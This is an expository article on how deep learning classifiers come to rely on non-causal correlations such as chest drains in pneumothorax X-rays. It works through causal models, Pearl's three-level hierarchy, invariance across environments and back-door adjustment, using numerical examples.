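# Non-causal correlations in deep learning classifiers: causal interventions and invariance-based training

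## How classifiers come to rely on non-causal correlations

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of several categories. Deep learning classifiers are neural networks with many layers. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. Relying on any property of the input that helps predict the label lowers the error, whether or not that property has anything to do with why the label is correct. If the property's correlation with the label later disappears or reverses, accuracy falls. Researchers call this reliance on non-causal correlations shortcut learning, and many call the correlations "spurious". Remedies based on causal theory either change the unwanted feature directly or compare datasets in which its correlation with the label differs.

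*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network can reach a low error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on cows on a beach. The idea comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which lists the tags a recognition system gave to photographs of cows. On pasture, the top tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. On a beach, the system gave only the tags "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

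Chest X-rays provide a better-measured example. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard image network to detect pneumothorax on a set of X-rays in which 75% of patients with the disease had a drain and 75% of those without it had none. They scored the network by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. On images where the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, the AUROC was 0.995. On images where only the healthy patients had drains, it was 0.226, so the network ranked the healthy patient higher in about 77% of pairs. The network had still learned to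 detect signs of the disease itself. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without drains, the AUROC was 0.73 on both sets of images.

Kina and Petersen built this correlation into their training data, and their test set held only 100 images. Studies that did not rearrange their data found a gap in the same direction, but its size varied a good deal. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own test, MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and reports, scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also inspected five images that an automatic labeller had marked as having no drains, and found drains in three. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models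 for Chest X-rays*, tested six published models, and five of them did better on images with drains. Some of the gap may arise because the disease is easier to see in one group of patients than in the other.

### Pooled data, environments and interventions

Ordinary training follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it looks for the function f with the smallest average loss,

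(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. The principle has good guarantees as long as new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Practitioners often arrange for this to be so by shuffling. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. The mixing threw away any record of which patterns held from one writer to the next.

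An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, a camera site or an experimental condition. For example, 80% of cow photographs might show pasture in one country and 90% in another. A predictor's risk in an environment is its expected loss there, and its worst-case risk is its highest risk across all the environments considered. ERM minimises the average loss over the mixture of environments in the training set, which puts no limit on the worst-case risk.

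A structural causal model makes it possible to state how environments may differ. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. A causal graph shows the same causes as arrows. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

X1 = noise with variance σ²  
Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²  
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

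Here X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X so that X takes the value x regardless of its usual causes. Questions about interventions form the middle level of Judea Pearl's hierarchy, between association and counterfactuals. More broadly, any replacement of an equation is an intervention, and each one creates a new environment.

The least-squares predictor of Y from both features gives X1 the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X2 the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. X2, the effect, gets nearly all the weight because it tracks Y with less noise than X1, the cause. If we set X2 to 1,000,000, Y does not change, since X2 is not one of its causes, but the prediction rises to more than 900,000. A predictor that uses only X1 has a coefficient of 1 at every value of σ², and this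 intervention does not change its prediction.

### Three sources of non-causal correlation

A correlation between a feature Z and the label Y is non-causal when it does not arise from Z causing Y. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen.

A common cause U may influence both variables, as in the graph Y ← U → Z. If a hospital sees sicker patients and uses a particular scanner, that scanner's traces will appear mostly on images of sick patients. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four scanners of the same model, which map how tissue absorbs laser light, and found that each had its own pattern of noise and faults. After they corrected the visible artefacts, a network could still identify which of two devices had produced a patient's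 image, with an AUROC of 1.0. They then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease. A classifier trained on data with a moderate correlation between device and disease did well only on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, and its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. A classifier trained on uncorrelated data performed about equally well on all the test sets.

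Selecting a sample can create a correlation between variables that are independent in the world. If S records whether an example enters the dataset, the graph is Y → S ← Z, and training uses only the examples with S = 1. For example, collectors might start with 100 photographs each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If they keep 80 of the cows on grass, 20 of the cows on sand, 20 of the camels on grass and 80 of the camels on sand, then 80% of the cows in the dataset stand on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the cow and camel correlation to this kind of selection, but farmers do keep cows on grass, so the correlation in real photographs probably comes from both selection and a common cause.

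Third, the label may cause the feature (Y → Z). The chest drain is an example, since doctors insert it to treat a pneumothorax.

Grunenwald and colleagues built all three kinds of correlation into text datasets. To imitate a feature produced by the label, they inserted a word tied to the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before the common function words of each text. For the common cause, they used a hidden random variable that influenced both the label and an inserted cue. For selection, they discarded texts until a chosen feature agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. They then trained a linear classifier by ERM on the outputs of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, and tested it on texts with the correlation reversed. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the reversal.

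| Source | Graph | Helpfulness of Amazon reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Y ← U → Z | 86.9 → 50.1 | 86.2 → 24.4 | 74.0 → 62.2 |
| Selection | Y → S ← Z | 84.3 → 54.4 | 92.6 → 75.6 | 79.4 → 20.9 |
| Produced by the label | Y → Z | 81.4 → 11.7 | 81.0 → 41.7 | 81.2 → 14.7 |

Accuracy fell in all nine cases, and the source that reduced it most varied by dataset. A complete reversal is more extreme than most changes a classifier would encounter in use, so these figures show how much the classifier relied on the feature but are a poor guide to how much accuracy it would lose under an ordinary change of conditions.

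### Causal and anticausal tasks

In a causal task the input causes the label, and in an anticausal task the label causes the input. Grunenwald and colleagues treat predicting a review's helpfulness as a causal task, because the text influences how readers vote on the review. They treat predicting a film's genre from its plot description as anticausal, because the genre shapes the description's vocabulary and themes.

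Researchers disagree about whether image classification is causal or anticausal. Arjovsky and colleagues present both positions in a fictional dialogue between two students. One recalls a lecture by Bernhard Schölkopf, who studies causality in machine learning and considers handwritten digit recognition anticausal because the digit the writer had in mind caused the pixels. On this view, the probability of a label given an image can easily vary between environments. The other student answers that most image datasets are labeled by people who look at the images, so the pixels cause the labels and the classifier imitates the annotators. If annotators everywhere follow nearly the same rule, the probability of a label given an image barely changes between environments. The first student accepts this for human annotations but points to X-ray images whose labels come from a biopsy of the same patient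 rather than from the image.

Much of the disagreement depends on what Y stands for. If Y is the annotator's verdict, the pixels cause Y, but if Y is the animal or the disease itself, Y causes the pixels. Both readings can apply to the same X-ray dataset. Pedersen and colleagues used a US National Institutes of Health collection whose compilers text-mined the labels from radiologists' reports. Those labels are largely verdicts on images, but a doctor who consults the classifier wants to know about the lung. Treating the labels as verdicts is also awkward because, if seeing a drain makes a radiologist more likely to report a pneumothorax, the drain is one of the causes of the label, and a classifier that relies on it is imitating the radiologist correctly.

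### Non-causal is not the same as unstable

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past. Other authors use the word for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object to this wider use and avoid the word. They argue that a correlation is not spurious if the label causes the feature. On the anticausal reading of images, in which the label causes the features, a cow causes the cow-shaped patch of pixels in its photograph, so the wider use would make the animal's outline a spurious feature.

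It is clearer to ask two separate questions. One is whether the correlation arises from the feature causing the label. The other is whether its strength or sign changes between environments, in which case it is unstable. The answers can combine in any way:

- The outline of a cow, on the anticausal reading, has a non-causal correlation with the label that is stable.
- The correlation between drains and pneumothorax is non-causal and unstable, since it depends on when a hospital takes its X-rays and how readily it treats.
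- In the three-variable model above, X1 causes Y, and its coefficient is the same in both environments.
- A cause can also have an unstable correlation with its effect. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a variant of their common-cause design in which the influence of U on the label changes from one environment to the next.

A correlation can be unstable even when no causal mechanism has changed. Suppose a sign appears on 80% of images of sick patients and 10% of images of healthy ones in every hospital. In a hospital where half the patients are sick, a patient with the sign has an 89% chance of being sick (0.40/(0.40 + 0.05)). Where 5% are sick, the chance is 30% (0.04/(0.04 + 0.095)). This change in class proportions is called label shift, and it is a particular problem in anticausal tasks. Grunenwald and colleagues held the class proportions constant in their experiments to exclude it.

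Comparing environments can show that a correlation is unstable, but it may not show the direction of causation. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the label generates both "invariant" features, whose relation to it is the same in every environment, and "environmental" features, whose relation to it varies. They note that the invariant features could just as well cause the label, because we cannot distinguish the two versions in advance. This limits what we can conclude from methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to find features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment.

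### The two-bit example

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to one label and two binary features in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The "shape" X1 disagrees with Y 25% of the time in every environment. The "colour" X2 disagrees with Y 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. The two features are independent given Y. They write the model with Y generating both features, X1 ← Y → X2, so both correlations are non-causal, but only the colour correlation is unstable. Reversing the arrow between X1 and Y would not change any probability in the example.

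Take the square loss, ½(f − Y)². The function that minimises its average is the mean of Y given the two features. In a pool with equal amounts of data from the two training environments, colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time. Suppose that both features equal 1. Either Y = 1 and both agree with it, with relative weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, or Y = −1 and both disagree, with relative weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The prediction is therefore

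(0.6375 − 0.0375)/(0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.8889.

If shape is 1 and colour is −1, the weight for Y = 1 is 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and the weight for Y = −1 is 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, which gives

(0.1125 − 0.2125)/(0.1125 + 0.2125) = −0.3077.

The other two values follow by symmetry:

| ERM prediction | X2 = 1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.8889 | −0.3077 |
| X1 = −1 | 0.3077 | −0.8889 |

Colour always determines the sign of the prediction, while shape affects only its size. If the sign is taken as a yes-or-no answer, the predictor is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, compared with 75% for a predictor that uses shape alone. In the test data, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, so the predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

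On the pooled data, the ERM predictor has an average loss of 0.218, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor that uses only shape. At test, the ERM loss is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting 0, while the shape predictor's loss is still 0.375. The ERM loss rises linearly with the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, and it exceeds the shape predictor's loss when that rate is above about 30%. If the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the ERM predictor's worst-case risk is about 1.09.

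The example is an abstract version of Coloured MNIST, a set of digit images that Arjovsky and colleagues tinted red or green with the same rates of disagreement. A network they trained on it by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. In both versions, the training data contain evidence against colour, because colour's rate of disagreement differs between the two environments and shape's does not. Pooling the environments replaces colour's 10% and 20% with a single 15%, which is lower than shape's 25%, so colour looks like the better feature.

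## Association, intervention and counterfactual questions about a classifier

Reversing the arrow between shape and label leaves every probability in the two-bit example as it was, but it changes what would happen if someone altered the shape. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels that keep such differences apart. His short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives a formal expression and everyday examples for each:

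- Association, P(y | x), is the probability that Y = y among cases in which we see X = x. What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability that Y = y after someone sets X to x. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

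Answering a question at one level does not generally answer questions at the next. A shop cannot be sure from past sales what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may react differently than they did when prices were high for some other reason. A drug trial does not show how a treated patient would have fared without the drug, because nobody can repeat the trial on the same patient.

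### How one model answers all three

A fully specified structural causal model determines the answers to associational, interventional and counterfactual questions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate them. We first collect all the noise terms into one variable U, so that each value u determines everything about one individual case. For an associational question, we solve the equations for every u and add up the probabilities of the values that produce the event in question. For an interventional question, we replace the equation for X before solving. For a counterfactual question, we keep only the values of u that are compatible with what actually happened, then replace the equation for X and solve again.

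One example is an invented drug for a disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all other patients die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did. Had the patients who went without the drug taken it, about 2% of those who died would have lived, and about 89% of those who lived would have died. A classifier trained on these records would predict survival more often for patients who took the drug. Its predictions would stay accurate as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way, but using them to decide who should take the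 drug could do great harm.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

In practice nobody has the full model, only data that it generated. Bareinboim and colleagues ask when data from a lower level would be enough to answer questions at a higher level. In their definition, level two collapses to level one for a given model if every other model with the same level-one probabilities also has the same level-two probabilities. We could then work out the effect of any intervention from correlations alone. They define the collapse of level three to level two in the same way. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, neither collapse occurs.

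The theorem covers models without causal cycles, with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values. Bareinboim and colleagues group together models that agree on every counterfactual probability, and they represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. "Almost every" means that the points at which a collapse occurs have a total volume (Lebesgue measure) of zero in this space, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over it has zero probability of having a collapse.

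The set of models in which one level collapses to the level below has zero volume, but it is not empty. Suppose that X is a fair coin and Y copies X. Any model that matches this one at levels one and two must also have Y copy X, so experiments would be enough to answer every counterfactual question. In every exception, level three collapses to level two, since level two never collapses to level one in any model. The exceptions matter more than their zero volume suggests, because engineers build deterministic systems on purpose, and a trained classifier is usually deterministic.

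The theorem also leaves much room for causal inference. It establishes that at least one higher-level question remains unanswered, but not necessarily all of them. It also applies to data without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that data combined with partial knowledge, such as a causal graph, often determine the effect of an intervention. Back-door adjustment, which averages over a common cause, is the best-known method of this kind.

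### Equal associations, different interventions

The two-bit example is enough to prove the gap between the first two levels. Let N1 be −1 with probability 0.25 and +1 otherwise. Let N2 be −1 with the probability that colour disagrees with the label, which is 0.1 or 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 at test. In model A, shape causes the label:

X1 = a fair coin, +1 or −1  
Y = X1 · N1  
X2 = Y · N2

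In model B, the label causes shape:

Y = a fair coin, +1 or −1  
X1 = Y · N1  
X2 = Y · N2

In both models, shape and label are both 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and both −1 with the same probability. Each of the two combinations in which they differ has probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Colour depends on the label through the same equation in A and B, so the two models have the same joint distribution of all three variables in every environment.

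If we set the shape to 1 in model A, the equation for the label becomes Y = 1 · N1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X1 = 1)) = 0.75. In model B, the equation for the label does not contain X1, so the intervention leaves the label's distribution unchanged and P(Y = 1 | do(X1 = 1)) = 0.5. The two models have the same joint distribution but give different answers, so the joint distribution does not determine the effect of the intervention.

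Testing for independence cannot tell the two models apart either, because shape and colour are independent given the label in both. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with a chain of three variables and its reversal, which imply the same single independence but different causal effects. An experiment could tell the models apart. If an experimenter took a hundred cases and set the shape to 1 in each, we would expect the label to be 1 in about 75 under model A and about 50 under model B.

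The data do limit P(Y = 1 | do(X1 = 1)) to between 0.375 and 0.875. Half of the examples already have a shape of 1, so setting it to 1 doesn't change them. Of these, 75% have a label of 1, so they contribute 0.375 to the probability. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on the unknown mechanism.

For images, the choice between models A and B depends on the earlier question of whether Y is the label an annotator gives or the animal's actual species. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) use the first definition in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, a survey of robustness methods. Under that definition, redrawing a pictured tortoise with the flippers and shell of a sea turtle changes Y, as in model A. If Y is the species of the photographed animal, redrawing the picture does not change Y, as in model B.

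### Equal interventions, different counterfactuals

Two fair coins, X and U, are enough to show the gap between levels two and three. Each lands independently on 0 or 1, and we observe X but not U. In one model Y = U, and in the other Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of the coins is 1. The table lists the four equally likely cases, with the value Y would have taken if X had taken its other value.

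| X | U | Y = U | Same case, X flipped | Y = X xor U | Same case, X flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 whichever value an experimenter gives X. Without intervention, each combination of X and Y has probability 1/4 in both models. A randomised trial of any size would therefore give the same results under either model.

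Suppose that X = 1 and Y = 0 in a particular case, and we ask whether Y would have been 1 had X been 0. If Y = U, then U must have been 0 and Y would still have been 0, so the counterfactual probability is 0. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 1 and Y would have been 1, so the counterfactual probability is 1. Bareinboim and colleagues give an equivalent example of a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment killed the patient, although its average effect is zero.

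Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example with the xor structure. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Your choice of guess has no effect on your expected winnings, but if you had guessed tails this time, you would have been $10,000 richer. We can say this confidently because we know how the game works. A trial measures outcomes in people who get a treatment and in other people who don't, so it cannot show how the two outcomes are related within one person. Wang and colleagues point out that counterfactuals depend on this relationship.

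### Changing the world and changing the classifier's input

Take a photograph from the two-bit example with shape 1 and colour 1. The ERM predictor gives it a score of 0.8889. "What happens if the colour changes to −1?" can mean at least three things:

- What happens to the true label if someone changes the colour?
- What happens to the classifier's output, over many photographs, if someone changes the colour in its input?
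- What would the output have been for this same photograph with the other colour?

In models A and B, changing the colour X2 does not change the true label, because the label's equation does not contain X2. Among photographs with shape 1, the label is 1 in 75% of cases whatever colour we give them. But the classifier's output changes a great deal. If we leave the shapes unchanged, the average output is (0.8889 + 0.3077)/2 = 0.598 when we set the colour input to 1 and −0.598 when we set it to −1. If the colour of this photograph had been −1, the output would have been −0.3077.

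We found the last three numbers by running the predictor. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why this is legitimate. They distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but we can change an input without changing the object. The algorithm's output has no causes other than its inputs, so we can compute an input's effect on the output without knowing what causes what in the outside world.

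Running the predictor says nothing about the true label. The answer for the label came from the equations of models A and B, and the data do not require either of them. In a third model, C, colour causes the label and the label causes shape:

X2 = a fair coin, +1 or −1  
Y = X2 · N2  
X1 = Y · N1

Model C has the same joint distribution as A and B in all three environments. But under C, setting the colour to 1 would make the label 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.8 in the training environments and 0.1 at test. If C were true, colour would be a cause of the label, and its effect would differ between environments. For real cows and pastures, we can dismiss such a model because we know, from sources other than the photographs, that grass does not affect whether an animal is a cow.

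The table compares the features on the pooled training data. The first four rows give the probability that the label is 1. The last row gives the rise in the ERM predictor's output when one input goes from −1 to 1 and the other stays the same.

| | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing that the feature is 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| After setting it to 1, model A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After setting it to 1, model B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
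| After setting it to 1, model C | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Rise in the predictor's output | 0.58 | 1.20 |

*Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x. By this definition, colour is null in models A and B, and shape is null in B and C. Both features are useful for prediction in all three models.

A common mistake is to infer which features a classifier uses from how its outputs correlate with them. In the pooled data, shape and colour agree 67.5% of the time. The best predictor that uses only shape, f = 0.5 · X1, therefore has an average output of 0.175 on photographs with colour 1 and −0.175 on the others, even though setting the colour has no effect on its output. The ERM predictor's average output is 0.70 on photographs that already have colour 1, but 0.598 when we set the colour to 1. The first average is higher because photographs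 that already have colour 1 also tend to have shape 1, whereas setting the colour doesn't change the shape.

Janzing and colleagues found this confusion in the theory behind SHAP, a popular method for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. In their example, the function is f(x1, x2) = x1, and the two inputs always happen to be equal. If we average over x1 given the observed value of x2, then x2 gets part of the credit, even though the function doesn't depend on it. If we instead intervene on x2, we average over x1 without that condition, and x2 gets no credit.

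The other mistake is to infer causes in the world from a classifier's behaviour. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure in the input raises the predicted number of drownings, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. The paper proves that, under four conditions, changing an input feature alters the prediction if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly, there must be no unobserved variables, no feature may be an effect of the outcome, and the independences in the data must match those in the causal graph.

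In models A and B, colour is an effect of the label, which breaks one of these conditions. Changing the colour moves the predicted probability of label 1 by 0.598, although colour has no effect on the label. The chest drain breaks the same condition. Cheng and colleagues consider the condition easy to check, because experts usually know whether a variable comes before or after an outcome. Unobserved causes are harder to exclude, and they can produce false positives even when no feature is an effect of the outcome.

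The answer also depends on whether we change the image or the object it shows. Erasing a drain from an X-ray doesn't affect the patient, but removing the drain from the patient's chest could let the lung collapse again. In the two-bit example, suppose shape, label and colour are all 1, and we change the shape to −1. If we change the shape only in the input, the output is 0.3077 under any causal model. If we change the object itself, the output is still 0.3077 under model B, because the label and colour stay the same. Under model A, the new shape changes the label to −1, which changes the colour to −1, and the output is −0.8889. Predicting the output after a change to the object therefore requires a causal model as well as the classifier.

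Even a counterfactual question about a single photograph is easy to answer when only the input changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines the counterfactual output as the one a network would have produced after the intervention with all other external factors held fixed. For a classifier with no randomness, the only such factor is the rest of the input, so running it once on the edited photograph gives the answer. Editing one feature of a real photograph without disturbing the others is much harder, and methods that train on edited examples must address this problem.

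Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which makes it harder to say what counts as "the same case" in a counterfactual question. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that, for such a model, associational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities take the same form if we condition only on the root variable, which has no causes inside the model. They still differ in meaning, because a counterfactual describes what might have happened rather than what was observed.

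### Whether deep learning is confined to association

Pearl has long argued that learning systems of this kind remain at level one, association. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), the science writer Dana Mackenzie recalls that *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Pearl, described the AI programs of the time as fitting functions to data. The classification is still standard. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists supervised and unsupervised learning under association and multi-armed bandits, which repeatedly choose an action and observe the payoff, under intervention.

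For a classifier trained by ERM on pooled data, the argument is sound. A function's average loss depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Models A, B and C share this distribution, so every function has the same average loss under all three. A larger network or more examples would not change this. The differences between the models matter only when conditions change, because many changes would have different effects under the three models.

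Training data need not come from a single distribution. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) contrasts probability, which is defined within one distribution, with invariance, which holds across several. If one large source repeats that the capital of France is Berlin, the statement becomes probable, but comparing it with other sources reveals the error. Recording which environment each example came from makes such comparisons possible. In the three-variable model, regressing Y on X2 alone gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² = 10 and 0.976 when σ² = 20. The coefficient from regressing Y on X1 alone does not change with σ².

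Because any replacement of an equation counts as an intervention, data labelled by environment can carry level-two information, but only with an added assumption. Without it, the environment is just one more variable, E, in a joint distribution with X1, X2 and Y, and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still applies. To treat a change of E as an intervention, we have to assume that E is not an effect of the other variables and that it changes only some of the equations. For example, if a hospital uses one particular scanner in intensive care, where many patients have drains, then having a drain affects which scanner a patient ends up in, so it would be a mistake to treat each scanner as an independent intervention.

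Even when the assumption holds, the data are informative only about the equations that changed. The environments in the two-bit example differ only in how colour relates to the label, and models A, B and C fit all of them, so the data cannot distinguish the three models. An environment in which an experimenter chose each shape by tossing a coin would distinguish A from B, because shape and label would still agree 75% of the time under A but only 50% of the time under B.

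Pearl makes a similar concession about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. He told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning is at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In Pearl's view, it would need a causal model to infer what an untried move would do, or what would follow from combining two actions it has only tried separately.

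In the same interview, Pearl said that language models had made him reconsider his proof that causal questions cannot be answered from observational data, because he had not considered that "text may contain information on levels two and three". He tested this with a firing squad example in which a captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. In real executions the riflemen always shoot together, so the records contain no case that would settle this. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl's explanation was that such programs can draw on causal statements in their training text without any experience of the events.

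Pearl did not conclude that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said, of the systems of 2023, that it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. In a later interview, summarised in *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he distinguished learning from causal models that people have written down from learning causality from data alone. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) goes further and argues that a model trained only on passive text can at most imitate the patterns of causal reasoning in human writing. A participant in the online discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues the opposite, that text is full of records of what people knew, decided and did, and what came of it, and that a learning algorithm can extract causal knowledge from those records.

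The theorem applies to samples of the variables themselves, such as a table of drains and diagnoses, so it does not settle which of these positions is right. A sentence stating that drains treat a collapsed lung supplies the kind of assumption that, by the theorem, such samples lack. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can then apply that assumption to an unfamiliar problem. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly separates recognizing causal relations that a text states or implies from causal prediction and counterfactual reasoning. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes failures on counterfactual questions to training data that cover mainly factual cases. The test questions in *Caliper* (2026) cover all three levels and are built from structural causal models whose variables have everyday names, such as "smoking", "tar deposit"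 and "cancer". A tester can rename the variables while keeping the same structure to see whether the answers depend on the familiar words.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neither correct causal assumptions nor the correct observational distribution is enough alone to answer questions at levels two and three. For example, someone who knows only that shape causes the label in model A cannot tell whether setting the shape to 1 gives a probability of 0.75 or 0.6.

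An image classifier trained only on pixels and labels has no such text to draw on. Models pre-trained on medical images and their reports, such as MedCLIP, do have some, but a model can have causal information without using it. A network that contained the correct causal graph of the two-bit example would still reach a lower loss on the pooled data by relying on colour.

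## Adjusting for a confounder when training a classifier

Ordinary training estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the label among images that look like X. Several research groups have instead trained classifiers to estimate P(Y | do(X)), hoping to remove the influence of anything that affects both the image and the label. They mainly use back-door adjustment, which averages over these common causes.

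A confounder is a common cause of X and Y. One example is a hospital Z with its own scanner and mix of patients, which gives the graph X ← Z → Y. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines a back-door path as a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. A set of variables Z meets the back-door criterion if it contains no direct or indirect effects of X and blocks every back-door path. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path that runs through it.

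To derive the adjustment formula, start by splitting the ordinary conditional probability by the value of Z:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X).

Now replace the equation for X, so that X no longer depends on Z. The distribution of Z stays the same, because Z is not an effect of X, and X no longer carries any information about Z. The weight P(z | X) therefore becomes P(z). The term P(Y | X, z) does not change, because the equation for Y is the same as before and, with Z fixed, X and Y are related only through the effect of X on Y. This gives

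P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 images. A scanner mark appears on 90% of the images from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B. The disease affects 80% of the patients in A and 20% of those in B. The mark has no effect on the disease, and within each hospital it is equally common among sick and healthy patients.

| Number of images | Marked, sick | Marked, healthy | Unmarked, sick | Unmarked, healthy |
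|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |

Of the 500 marked images, 370 show sick patients, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.74. The first formula gives the same value, since a marked image comes from hospital A with probability 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The adjusted formula weights each hospital by its overall share of one half, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. For unmarked images, adjustment changes the probability from 0.26 to 0.5, so the mark no longer helps predict the disease.

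### When the data record the confounder

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses a confounder of this kind. The task was to classify the social history sections of clinical notes by whether they documented drug abuse. Some notes came from pain patients at the University of Washington and others from intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III database. Drug abuse was documented in 41.1% of the University of Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III notes, probably because the two sites had sampled their notes differently.

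They trained a logistic regression on the text features plus an indicator of each note's source. With the indicator included, the model tends to put less weight on words that only reveal where a note was written. To classify a new note, they computed the probability as if the note came from each of the two sources, then averaged the results, weighting each by that source's share of the training data. This doesn't require knowing the new note's source.

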